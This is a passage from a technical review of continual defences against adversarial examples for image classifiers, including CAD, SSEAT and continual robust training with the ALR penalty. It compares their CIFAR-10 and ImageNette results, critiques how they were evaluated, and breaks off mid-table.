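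SSEAT was the strongest baseline over seven attacks on ImageNet-1K in Wang and colleagues' 2025 work on DDeR, but they objected that replay buffers require a lot of storage and raise privacy concerns. Storage is hardly a problem on CIFAR-10, where 1,000 uncompressed images take up about 3 megabytes, compared with roughly 45 megabytes for the copy of the old ResNet-18 that SSEAT needs for its penalty. The privacy concern is more serious, because the pictures in the buffer are still recognizable under the adversarial noise.

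## CAD, 2023 to 2025: adapting to nine attacks from a few examples of each

Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD) stores only averages of a network's internal features, not images. It first appeared in December 2023, before AIR and SSEAT, and was revised in 2025. CAD is designed for a classifier that is already in use when new attacks emerge. For each new attack, the defender collects ten correctly labeled adversarial examples per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10.

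The developers required the defence to adapt to new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on both unaltered and attacked images.

In CAD's gray-box threat model, the attacker knows the original classifier, including its weights, and makes adversarial examples against it, but knows nothing about the defence. CAD leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a defence network, which learns to classify adversarial examples, and a much smaller network, which estimates whether an image is adversarial.

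### A separate set of classes for each attack

Zhou and Hua argued that a cat still looks like a cat under any attack, so all attacks can share one set of output classes. CAD gives every attack its own set. If the dataset has N classes, class y under attack i gets this label:

$$y^i = y + N \times i$$

The initial attack is number 0. Cats are class 3 in CIFAR-10, so a cat under attack 3 has the label 3 + 10 × 3 = 33. To recover the class, CAD divides the predicted label by N and keeps the remainder, which turns 33 back into 3. CAD can get the class right even if it gets the attack wrong. If it mistakes a cat under attack 3 for a cat under attack 1, it predicts 13, and the remainder is still 3.

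In the first stage, the developers make PGD examples from the training images by attacking the original classifier, and train the defence network on them for 100 passes. They then freeze its feature extractor. Each later stage trains only the last layer, for four passes over the new examples.

The last layer holds one vector for each output class and predicts the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's features. Each new attack adds N vectors. These can cause forgetting even though the features are frozen, because an image that was closest in angle to an old vector may now be closer to a new one.

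Suppose the features have only two dimensions, the vector for trucks under PGD points at 0°, and the features of those trucks range from −30° to 30°. If the vector for cars under the next attack points at 40°, CAD would now classify every truck above 20° as a car, because those trucks are closer to the car vector than to their own.

### Reserved space and stored averages

CAD has two protections against this. The first reserves space for future classes during the PGD stage, the only stage when the features can change. Ordinary training tends to spread the existing classes across the whole feature space. CAD adds spare classes that have no images of their own and trains the network to assign blends of two images' internal features to them. This leaves gaps between the real classes where later attacks can fit. The technique comes from FACT, a 2022 method for learning new classes from a few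 examples.

The second protection is a form of replay. After each stage, CAD stores one average feature vector for each class under that attack. Later stages train the last layer on these averages as well as on the new examples, with the loss

$$L = L_{new} + L_{proto}$$

where L_new is the classification loss on the new attack and L_proto is the loss on the stored averages. In the truck example, the average at 0° keeps its label of "truck under PGD", so training penalizes a high score for cars there and pushes the car vector away. The averages stay valid because the feature extractor is frozen. If the features kept changing, an old average would gradually stop matching what the network computes for old attacks.

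The averages take up little memory. The CIFAR-10 defence network represents each image with 640 numbers, so ten averages need about 25 kilobytes, which matches the growth per stage the developers measured and is less than a hundredth of the size of SSEAT's buffer.

A class's average doesn't measure how widely the class spreads. With the car vector at 40°, the average truck at 0° is still on the correct side of the boundary, but the trucks between 20° and 30° are not. By 2021, one method already replayed class averages, adding random noise around each one to imitate the spread, with the same amount of noise for every class.

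Later methods store more information about each attack. DDeR (Wang et al., 2025) keeps a covariance as well as a mean. *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* uses a mixture of Gaussians, which cut the distance between replayed and real adversarial features by about 40% compared with a single Gaussian. Neither work used CAD as a baseline, so the results don't show how much accuracy CAD loses by storing only averages.

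CAD's developers tested the two protections on CIFAR-10 with PGD followed by three other attacks. The complete method finished with an average accuracy of 85.3% over the four attacks, compared with 78.5% without the stored averages and 71.8% without the reserved space. Removing the reserved space therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as removing the stored averages. The stored averages made almost no difference after the first new attack (89.9% with them, 89.5% without) but helped from the second onwards.

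### Combining the two networks

The defence network is poor at classifying ordinary pictures, so CAD combines its scores with those of the original classifier:

$$s(x) = w_1\, f_{orig}(x) + w_2\, f_{def}(x)$$

A small four-layer network computes the two weights from the image. It is trained only once, before any new attack appears, and without examples of real attacks. Its training task is to tell unaltered images from copies with random noise added to single pixels or small blocks.

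On CIFAR-10, the combined system classified 95.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.4% for the original classifier. The defence network alone classified 94.5% of PGD examples correctly but only 55.9% of unaltered images.

That gap is a warning sign, as were the gap in Cai and colleagues' house-number results and the much smaller one in SSEAT's. The noise may reveal the correct label, which is more likely here because PGD always targeted the same fixed classifier and the defence network trained on the noise for 100 passes. If CAD's defence network relies mainly on the noise, it would struggle with pictures that have none.

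The weighting network's results are also surprisingly good. Removing it left all four reported accuracies on attacks unchanged to one decimal place. The weighting network must therefore have passed almost every attacked image to the defence network, including images changed in ways that look nothing like the noise it trained on, unless the developers measured those accuracies on the defence network alone.

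### Nine attacks under four norms

In the main test of forgetting, CAD faced nine attacks on CIFAR-10. The first three were ℓ∞ attacks, followed by two ℓ2 attacks, Carlini and Wagner (CW) and DeepFool, and two ℓ1 attacks, EAD and EADEN. The last two, OnePixel and SparseFool, have an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. Despite its name, OnePixel could change 50 of the 1,024 pixels.

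The table gives the average accuracy over all attacks up to and including the newest. "Separate networks" is a version of CAD without limits on memory or data. It trains a new defence network for each attack, using 1,000 examples per class.

| Newest attack | Norm | EWC | FACT | CAD | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 95.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| SNIM | ℓ∞ | 68.2% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 95.5% |
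| VNIM | ℓ∞ | 67.0% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| CW | ℓ2 | 23.7% | 81.5% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 23.6% | 80.9% | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| EAD | ℓ1 | 23.7% | 78.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% |
| EADEN | ℓ1 | 26.9% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| OnePixel | ℓ0 | 25.9% | 78.2% | 82.8% | 96.0% |
| SparseFool | ℓ0 | 22.2% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 95.2% |

The developers call these figures average incremental accuracy, but each is an average over the attacks at a single stage, not a running mean over the stages. EWC's scores confirm this, because a running mean could fall from 67.0% to 23.7% in one stage only if the newest value were negative.

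EWC certainly forgot some of its robustness to earlier attacks. Its accuracy on the first three attacks averaged 67.0% before the CW stage, and its accuracy on all four averaged 23.7% afterwards. Even if it scored 0% on CW, its average on the first three was at most 31.6%, so it lost at least 35 points on them in one stage.

CAD's average accuracy doesn't show whether it forgot earlier attacks or failed to learn new ones. In the last stage, the average fell from 82.8% over eight attacks to 78.2% over nine. If CAD forgot nothing, its accuracy on the ninth attack, SparseFool, was only 41.4%. If it learned SparseFool as well as the others, reaching 82.8%, it lost an average of about 5 points on the earlier attacks. The ablation of the stored averages supports the developers' claim that CAD reduces forgetting, but a full table of accuracy on each attack after each stage would show by how much.

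EWC was also a weak baseline here. Its penalty still lets all the weights change, and the developers apparently trained it for 100 passes on the same small sets of examples, which risks overfitting. They ran it with a toolbox for learning new classes, whereas Zhou and Hua tested it on a single set of classes shared by all attacks. CAD scored 3.6 points higher than FACT, which is a fairer comparison because it was designed for small samples and was the source of CAD's idea of reserved space.

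The separate networks stayed near 95% throughout, so a system of several networks can handle all nine attacks as tested. CAD ended 17 points lower. The gap has at least two causes, which the experiment doesn't distinguish: the separate networks had a hundred times as many examples of each attack, and they had different features for each one. They also needed 558 megabytes for the defence networks after three new attacks, compared with 141 megabytes for CAD.

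### Do the few examples matter?

CAD did even better on a sequence of nine ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4% to 95.4%, about 10 points above the best competing defence, which removes noise from images before classifying them. Its accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, was 81.9% to 83.7%.

These scores were measured just after CAD adapted to each attack, so they show how well it learns new attacks but not how well it retains robustness to earlier ones. The same applies to the tests in which the developers reversed the order of the attacks or raised the PGD budget, two factors that Zhou and Hua had criticized CAD for ignoring. Reversing the order hardly changed the scores, but all nine attacks are closely related and differ little in difficulty.

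The number of examples per class also made little difference. In the sequence of PGD, CW, EAD and OnePixel, the final average accuracy was 85.5% with 15 examples per class, 85.3% with ten, 84.6% with five and 83.4% with one. CAD's developers took this as evidence that it adapts well with very little data.

Another possible explanation is that the defence network already classified most of the new examples correctly after its PGD stage. With one example per class, CAD uses only ten images of each new attack, and a network can't learn much about an attack from ten images. A test with no examples would show whether the updates helped, but the developers tried no fewer than one per class. The explanation is plausible for ℓ∞ attacks, since SSEAT's experiments suggest that resistance to a few of them carries over to most of the others.

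### Levelling off after about 30 simulated attacks

The CAD paper also reports that accuracy on unseen attacks levels off after about 30 stages, and suggests that CAD could become a lasting defence once it has adapted to a varied enough set of attacks.

This claim rests on attacks simulated with Perturbation Forgery, a four-step method for training detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds the method around the noise of one known attack, usually FGSM.

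1. Attack a set of images and subtract the originals, which leaves the noise.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the noise by estimating its mean and covariance.
3. Shift the mean and covariance at random to get a slightly different distribution.
4. Draw noise from the new distribution, keep only the parts that fall on detailed or prominent areas of a picture, and add them to the picture.

Repeating the last two steps produces as many simulated attacks as the developer wants. Wang and colleagues argue that with enough repetitions, the simulated distributions cover those of all real attacks. In their theorem, they assume that adversarial noise is Gaussian and that different attacks have similar means and spreads. They then prove that the attacks' distributions are close together, which adds little to the assumption.

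The simulated noise also isn't adversarial. Gaussian noise may have the same average and spread as FGSM noise, but it doesn't follow the gradient, so nothing makes it raise the loss. A detector can still learn from it because the detector only has to recognize that an image looks unnatural. But a classifier that correctly labels images with this noise may still be vulnerable to an attack optimized against it.

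The levelling-off may mean that 30 simulated attacks exhaust the variety the simulation can produce, if each is a small variation on FGSM noise. It could also mean that, with the feature extractor frozen, training the last layer further brings no more improvement. Neither explanation implies that CAD would resist a new kind of attack. In the sequence of nine real attacks under different norms, CAD's average was still falling in the last stage, by 4.6 points.

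A long sequence of attacks also adds many output classes to the defence network, which the developers acknowledge could reduce accuracy. After 30 new attacks, the network would have 310 classes on CIFAR-10 and 31,000 on the full ImageNet-1K.

### Attacks on the original classifier only

CAD's main limitation is that it was tested only with attacks on the original classifier, which has no defence of its own, and not with attacks on the combined system. An attacker who knew about CAD could compute gradients through all three networks at once and look for noise that fools the combined system, and CAD's training does not prepare it for this.

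CAD's defence network trains on adversarial examples made against another network, whereas standard adversarial training uses examples made against the network being trained. The defence network may therefore never have trained on attacks that target its own weaknesses.

The test with larger budgets fits this explanation, since CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.4% as the PGD budget rose in stages from 8/255 to 20/255. SSEAT's accuracy was similarly stable, probably also because the attacks did not target the network under test.

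CAD's lead over adversarially trained networks may come partly from this difference. TRADES scored 55.8% under PGD on CIFAR-10, about its usual score when attacked directly. If the developers attacked the adversarially trained networks directly but attacked CAD only through the original classifier, CAD had a much easier test.

An attacker could also target the weighting network, because CAD, like the ensembles that Tramèr and Boneh warned about, depends on giving the right network the most weight. The attacker could look for noise that fools the original classifier and also makes the weighting network treat the image as unaltered, so that the defence network has little influence on the answer.

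Wang and colleagues tried a similar combined attack on their own detector. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained with Perturbation Forgery scored above 0.99 against attackers who did not know about them. When the attack also targeted the detector, the average was 0.91, which they call robust. Their attack gave fixed, equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and a better balance might have lowered the score further.

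The random-noise training behind CAD's weighting network may be less effective against attacks that use diffusion models, even when the attacker knows nothing about the training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, a detector trained this way had an AUROC of about 0.98 on gradient-based attacks but only 0.89 on two diffusion-based attacks, which produce more natural-looking changes. CAD's two main sequences contain no diffusion-based attacks.

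The gray-box assumption also becomes less realistic once CAD is in use, because an attacker who doesn't know how it works can still send it images and observe the answers, which is all that Square Attack requires. The developers argue that continual defence is needed because new attacks exploit the weaknesses of existing defences. In their experiments, however, each new attack targets the original classifier rather than the defended one.

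### Training on examples that attackers may supply

CAD's developers suggest collecting adversarial examples from the internet. This creates another risk, because attackers can post images chosen to spoil the next update.

A planted image can skew a class average more easily when the sample is small. One planted image among ten moves the average a tenth of the way toward that image's features. With one example per class, the planted image alone determines the average. CAD replays the stored averages in every later stage, so the effect of a bad example could last.

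Wrong labels would do more damage. If an attacker supplied images of trucks with adversarial noise, labelled as cars, CAD would place its new car vector among the trucks and could then classify other attacked trucks as cars. The averages from earlier attacks would counter this only where they lie close to the new vector. A defender could prevent it by checking every label by hand, which is practical for 100 images.

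CAD's design partly limits the damage. An update can't change the frozen features or the original classifier, which handles most unaltered images, so a poisoned update would mainly affect adversarial examples. The defender could also test each update on trusted examples of old attacks before using it, but would have to store those examples.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, tested data poisoning attacks on continual learners. Their networks learned the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 one at a time, and the attacker altered the training data of one stage. In one attack, the attacker labeled all the images of one class as a class the network would learn later. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62% on MNIST and up to 40% on CIFAR-10.

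The 40% drop occurred with DER (dynamically expandable representation), which freezes its old feature extractors, as CAD does, but adds a new one at each stage. Freezing gave DER some protection. When Kluss and Bunzel used PGD to push a new class's training images towards the label of the previous class, accuracy on the new class fell to almost zero with all three methods they tested, but DER did not forget earlier classes. Another attack, which replaced one class's images with those of a later class, increased forgetting in all three methods, by up to about 25%.

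These results apply to CAD only by analogy. None of the three methods was a defence against adversarial examples or learned from ten images per class. The attacks that swapped labels or images altered the whole stage, while someone posting images online might control only a few of the examples a defender collects. The PGD-based attacks changed fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a stage, but with a large ℓ2 budget of 6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows an average change of about 28/255 per colour value, more than three times CAD's usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

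The exchanged labels would also have a different effect in CAD. They harmed the other methods by making one output class stand for two kinds of image. CAD creates new output classes at every stage, so a truck wrongly labelled as a car would not conflict with earlier cars during training. The error would appear only when CAD takes the remainder and maps both classes to "car". An experiment that adds one to ten bad examples per class to a CAD update would measure the risk directly.

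## Continual robust training, 2025: four unlike attacks and a penalty on output drift

In their 2025 work on continual robust training, Dai and colleagues attacked every updated network directly, using full knowledge of its weights to make new adversarial examples each time, whereas CAD's developers never attacked their complete defence. The four attacks Dai and colleagues used also differ from one another far more than FGSM and PGD do. Two add noise under different norms, one warps the image, and one shifts its colours.

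The defender in this setting knows more than CAD's. When a new attack appears, the defender learns how it works and can run it on any labelled training image. The defender can also still run the old attacks, so there is no need to store examples, unlike in SSEAT. However, the defender has little time.

### Two thresholds and a grace period

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named this problem continual adaptive robustness. They objected that researchers usually treat a defence as beaten once a new attack succeeds, although anyone running a real system would repair it and carry on. They also doubted that a single model could resist every future attack. On a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence had 3.30% accuracy under the most damaging attack.

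The 2025 definition has two loss thresholds and a deadline. K(t) is the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, and L(h_t, t) is the loss of the model then in use, taking the worst attack in K(t) for each image. The model must satisfy

$$L(h_t, t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{unknown} & \text{if the defender discovered an attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{known} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

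where δ_known is smaller than δ_unknown and Δt is the grace period. If the loss simply counts errors, it equals 1 minus union accuracy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a defender tolerates a loss of up to 0.6 in normal times and 0.8 during a 12-hour grace period after a new attack appears. The current model has 42% union accuracy on two kinds of noise, so it meets the normal limit. A research group then publishes a third attack, StAdv. Union accuracy over all three attacks may fall as low as 20% during the grace period, but an updated model must bring it back to at least 40% by the end.

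Two simple strategies do badly here. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks needs a long grace period. A single general-purpose model needs no updates, but the defender has to tolerate a high loss permanently.

The 2024 definition was stricter in two ways. It set a limit on errors on unaltered images, and it held the defender to the looser threshold even for attacks that only the attacker knew about. The 2025 definition counts an attack only once the defender has discovered it. Neither paper gives values for the thresholds or the grace period, so the experiments can rank methods but cannot show that any of them meets the definition.

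Dai and colleagues' position paper also describes a harder problem, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the attacked inputs, without labels or clean originals. An attacker could then poison the updates, as with CAD. A defender who knows how the attack works avoids this risk by making all the training examples.

### Training on the newest attack only

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, using ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. They then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 8/255, and ReColor, in that order. After introducing each one, they fine-tuned the network for ten more passes at a much lower learning rate.

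The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness scores come from AutoAttack. The StAdv and ReColor scores are less certain because they come from attacks run for only 20 optimization steps.

The table gives the results when each fine-tuning stage used only the newest attack.

| Latest training | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
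| StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| ReColor | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the network's ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ noise then lowered its StAdv accuracy by 43 points, and fine-tuning on ReColor removed most of the StAdv accuracy that remained. The final network averaged 42.26% over the four attacks, 6 points more than at the start, but an attacker who could choose among them would succeed on more than 97% of images.

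Joint training helps separate the causes of the first loss. Three networks trained from scratch on ℓ2 and StAdv together, each combining the attacks differently, had between 57.77% and 62.17% ℓ2 accuracy. So 8 to 12 of the 24 points lost may reflect a conflict between the attacks or the limits of joint training, and the other 12 to 17 come from training in sequence.

The collapse on StAdv results mostly from training on the attacks in sequence. A network trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 52.30% on StAdv and 41.69% on ℓ∞ noise, so one network can resist both reasonably well.

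### Why resistance to ℓ2 came back

The network saw no ℓ2 examples in the ℓ∞ stage, yet its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 45.45% to 70.53%, slightly above where it began.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets overlap a great deal. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values moves each by about 2/255, well inside the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An evenly spread change of that length exceeds the ℓ∞ budget only if it affects fewer than about 250 values. Training on ℓ∞ noise therefore covers many of the perturbations an ℓ2 attacker would use.

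Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, measured 59.8% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks in a CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. After they fine-tuned it for three passes on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, that accuracy rose to 68.1%, still without any ℓ2 examples. They explain the gain by showing that a linear classifier that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also resists any combination of the two, and that those combinations include a fairly large ℓ2 ball. They expect this to hold approximately for neural networks.

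StAdv is not closely related to any other attack in the sequence. Dai and colleagues trained one network only on StAdv, and it had 5.48% accuracy on ℓ2 attacks and 0.07% on ℓ∞. A network trained only on ℓ∞ noise had 6.34% accuracy on StAdv. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training on elastic deformations, another way of warping a picture, transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to them.

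Tramèr and Boneh's simple model, in which the data have one strong feature and several weak ones, suggests why warping and noise push a network to rely on different features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists noise. But an attacker who can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. Their proof does not cover StAdv, which is more flexible than a shift, but the same reasoning may apply.

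Overlap alone doesn't account for the full recovery. When Dai and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ℓ∞ noise, it reached about 59% ℓ2 accuracy, 11 points below the recovered network. They also ran the attacks in a different order, starting with ℓ∞, followed by StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. Accuracy on ℓ∞ noise fell from 51.44% to 31.14% and then to 25.27%, but rose to 44.93% after the ℓ2 stage. A network trained from scratch on ℓ2 attacks reaches only about 28% on ℓ∞ noise.

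The network's weights probably retained some of what it learned in the first stage, even while its accuracy on that stage's attack was low. Ten passes at a low learning rate may not change the weights much. Training a network on StAdv and then on ℓ∞ noise, with no ℓ2 stage, would show how much of the recovery depends on the ℓ2 training.

The recovery also affects how we measure forgetting. Measured from its score just after learning each attack, the network lost 3.2 points on ℓ2, 50.6 on StAdv and 12.0 on ℓ∞, an average of 21.9. The ℓ2 loss would have been about 24 points if the sequence had stopped after StAdv, so a low final figure can mean that a related attack came late. Dai and colleagues had similarly warned in their position paper that using a single fixed order could make comparisons unfair, since some methods may adapt more easily to one order than another.

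### Rerunning the old attacks

Dai and colleagues compared two forms of replay. Both run the old attacks again on the current network.

Worst-attack replay runs every known attack on every training image and trains on the resulting example with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh had used the same rule for joint training. The computation per image grows with the number of attacks, so the last update took 8.45 hours, compared with 4.00 for the first.

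Sampled replay, which generalizes Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method, uses one attack per batch. The defender keeps a running average of the network's error on each attack and picks the next attack with a probability proportional to that error:

$$P(\text{attack } a) = \frac{err(a)}{\sum_{b \in K(t)} err(b)}$$

If the error rates were 31% on ℓ2, 55% on StAdv, 64% on ℓ∞ and 32% on ReColor, close to the final test results for this method, they would add up to 182%. The model would then train on ℓ∞ noise in 64/182, or 35%, of the batches, on StAdv in 30%, and on each of the other two in 17% or 18%. It trains most often on the attacks that still cause the most errors, and each update takes about the same time regardless of the number of attacks.

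The table gives the results after all four stages, including two versions with ALR, the penalty that Dai and colleagues proposed.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| Sampled replay | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| Worst-attack replay | 83.64% | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% |
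| Newest attack only, with ALR | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |
| Sampled replay, with ALR | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Replay made by far the largest difference. Without any penalty, sampled replay raised union accuracy from 2.49% to 29.44%. Worst-attack replay raised it to 36.02%, close to the 37.44% that joint training reached with the same worst-attack rule.

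The 7-point gap between the two forms of replay comes mainly from StAdv. In Croce and Hein's experiments, which used only ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, choosing one attack per batch reached the same union accuracy as the worst-attack rule (42.2%) in about a third of the time. Their method could skip ℓ2 because training on the other two norms also protected against it. Training on a batch of noise does little to protect against StAdv, so StAdv needs its own batches, and ten passes may not include enough of them.

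### A penalty on how far attacks move the logits

Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) penalizes the distance between the network's logits for a clean image and for an attacked version of it:

$$R_{ALR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits, C(x_i) is the set of changes the attack allows to image x_i, and m is the number of images. Training minimizes the usual adversarial loss plus λ times this penalty. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits. The attack can be of any kind, including StAdv.

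Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are (4, 1, 0) on a clean picture of a cat and (2, 3, 0) after an attack. The distance between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so with λ = 0.5 the image adds about 1.4 to the loss.

Unlike AIR, SSEAT and LFL, which compare the new network with an old one, ALR compares one network's logits on two versions of the same image. This limits how much an attack changes that network's outputs, but it doesn't tie them to the previous network's outputs, so the defender keeps no copy of the previous network. ALR resembles TRADES, but it penalizes the distance between logits rather than the KL divergence between probabilities.

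Finding the maximum in the formula requires a separate attack that looks for the most distant logits instead of the highest classification loss. Dai and colleagues used a single step for this attack to save time, but still used ten steps to generate the adversarial training examples.

### The bound behind the penalty

Their theorem concerns one network h under two attacks. L₁ is its expected loss under the more damaging attack and L₂ its expected loss under the other. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the logits of image x, measured as in the ALR penalty. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of n sample images,

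$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i)\bigr] + D$$

M₁ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit. D allows for measuring the distances on a sample:

$$D = M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\rho/2)}{-2n}}$$

M₂ is the largest possible loss. With M₂ = 1, 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If one attack can move an image's logits by at most 1 unit and the other by at most 2, the two attacked outputs are at most 3 units apart. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, M₁ is about 1.4, so the two losses differ by at most 4.2 on that image. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the bound can be very loose.

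The gap between a network's losses under two attacks can shrink while the network loses robustness to the earlier one. For example, if fine-tuning raised the loss under ℓ2 attacks from 0.9 to 2.0 and lowered the loss under StAdv from 3.0 to 1.8 (invented figures), the gap would shrink from 2.1 to 0.2 while the ℓ2 loss more than doubled. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same logits has no gap and no penalty, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Measuring forgetting requires comparing the network before and after fine-tuning under the same attack, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which compares two attacks on a single network, does not extend to this.

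A more useful corollary puts the same limit on the gap between the loss under the worse of the two attacks and the loss on clean images. If a network classifies clean images well and neither attack can move its logits far, it must resist both attacks. But when fine-tuning uses only the newest attack, the penalty covers only that attack, so the logit distances under the old one can grow. With sampled replay, the penalty covers each attack in turn.

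The theorem's assumptions also mean that its bound does not apply to the accuracies in the tables. Accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. That loss jumps when an image crosses a class boundary, however little the logits move, so it has no finite M₁. Cross-entropy has a finite M₁, and its maximum is also finite if the logits stay within some range, so the bound applies to cross-entropy under that condition.

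To check the corollary, Dai and colleagues tracked its two sides, the loss gap and the logit distances, during 25 passes of fine-tuning from ℓ2 to StAdv. The two rose and fell together. Both grew during fine-tuning even with ALR, but they were lower than without it. ALR's benefit was clearer in the losses themselves. Without it, the loss under the worse attack rose as the clean loss fell, while with ALR both losses fell.

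### Better retention or a better start?

After fine-tuning on StAdv alone, the network with ALR lost 7.62 points of ℓ2 accuracy, from 69.84% to 62.22%, compared with 24.25 points without ALR. After the ℓ∞ stage, it lost 14 points on StAdv, compared with 43 without ALR.

However, the two networks differed in StAdv accuracy before the StAdv stage, because Dai and colleagues had also used ALR in the initial ℓ2 training of one, at twice the later strength. That network already had 48.23% accuracy on StAdv, which it had never seen, compared with 2.08% for the ordinary one. It had to gain only 13 points in the StAdv stage to reach about 60%, whereas the ordinary network gained 52. With less to learn, a network changes less, and that alone may reduce forgetting.

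The effect of the starting model is even clearer in union accuracy. Before any fine-tuning, the ALR network scored 31.27% over all four attacks, higher than the 29.44% that sampled replay without ALR reached after all its updates. Three rounds of sampled replay with ALR then raised the score by only 3.65 points, to 34.92%.

In the last stage, when fine-tuning used only the newest attack, ReColor, ALR did not reduce the loss of robustness to noise attacks. The network trained with ALR lost 7.6 points on ℓ2 and 14.7 on ℓ∞, compared with 4.1 and 12.0 without ALR. This fits the weakness in the theory, since the penalty in that stage limited only the output changes that ReColor causes.

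Dai and colleagues ran an ablation in which the runs being compared started from the same models. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, they trained networks on one attack without any penalty, then fine-tuned them on a second attack with sampled replay, once with ALR and once without. They used 12 attacks, eight of them from a benchmark that includes artificial snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. This gave 144 pairs, including those in which the second attack was a stronger version of the first.

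ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points when StAdv came first and the kaleidoscope attack second. Accuracy on the new attack often rose too, but accuracy on unaltered images fell. Accuracy on the initial attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞ noise.

In the fairest test of retention, ALR did not reliably preserve robustness to the old attack. The test may understate ALR's effect, because both versions replayed the old attack, which left less forgetting to prevent. Fine-tuning the same ordinary network on the newest attack alone, with and without ALR, would measure retention more directly.

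The better start helps during the grace period, when StAdv has appeared but the old model stays in use until the update is ready. Without ALR, that model's union accuracy over ℓ2 and StAdv can be at most 2.08%, whereas the ALR network classifies almost half of the StAdv examples correctly.

There is some reason to doubt the StAdv scores. In tests of initial training, networks trained on elastic deformations scored 7.50%, 51.42%, 17.64% and 40.11% on StAdv at ALR strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Robustness would not normally vary so erratically. The cause may be chance variation between training runs, but gradient masking may also have made a 20-step attack fail on some of these networks. A gradient-free StAdv attack could settle the question. When ℓ2 training came first, StAdv accuracy rose steadily with the strength of the penalty, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the 48.23%.

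### Random noise instead of an attack

Replacing the worst-case change in ALR with random noise avoids the extra attack, and it worked about as well in initial training. Dai and colleagues tested networks against all 12 attacks. For networks trained on ℓ2 attacks, union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 6.23% with uniform noise and to 5.94% with ALR. For networks trained on ℓ∞ noise, it rose from 1.31% to 8.36% with uniform noise and to 5.52% with ALR.

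The noise penalty reduced robustness to the attack used in training more than ALR did. With uniform noise, accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks fell from 50.98% to 40.59%, whereas ALR left it unchanged. The same weakness probably explains why noise penalties lowered union accuracy for many of the 144 pairs in fine-tuning. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so keeping the logits steady under noise does little to keep them steady under attack. The penalty also competes with the adversarial loss for the network's capacity.

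The strength of the uniform noise, which ranged from −2 to 2, may have added to the harm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong hides the picture almost completely, and the penalty then pushes the network to produce similar logits for a photograph and for near-pure noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 was far milder but also did harm.

### Accuracy for the hours spent

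ALR makes initial training slower and lets the defender use the cheaper form of replay. The main results give these training times in hours.

| Method | Initial training | Three updates | Total | Final union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
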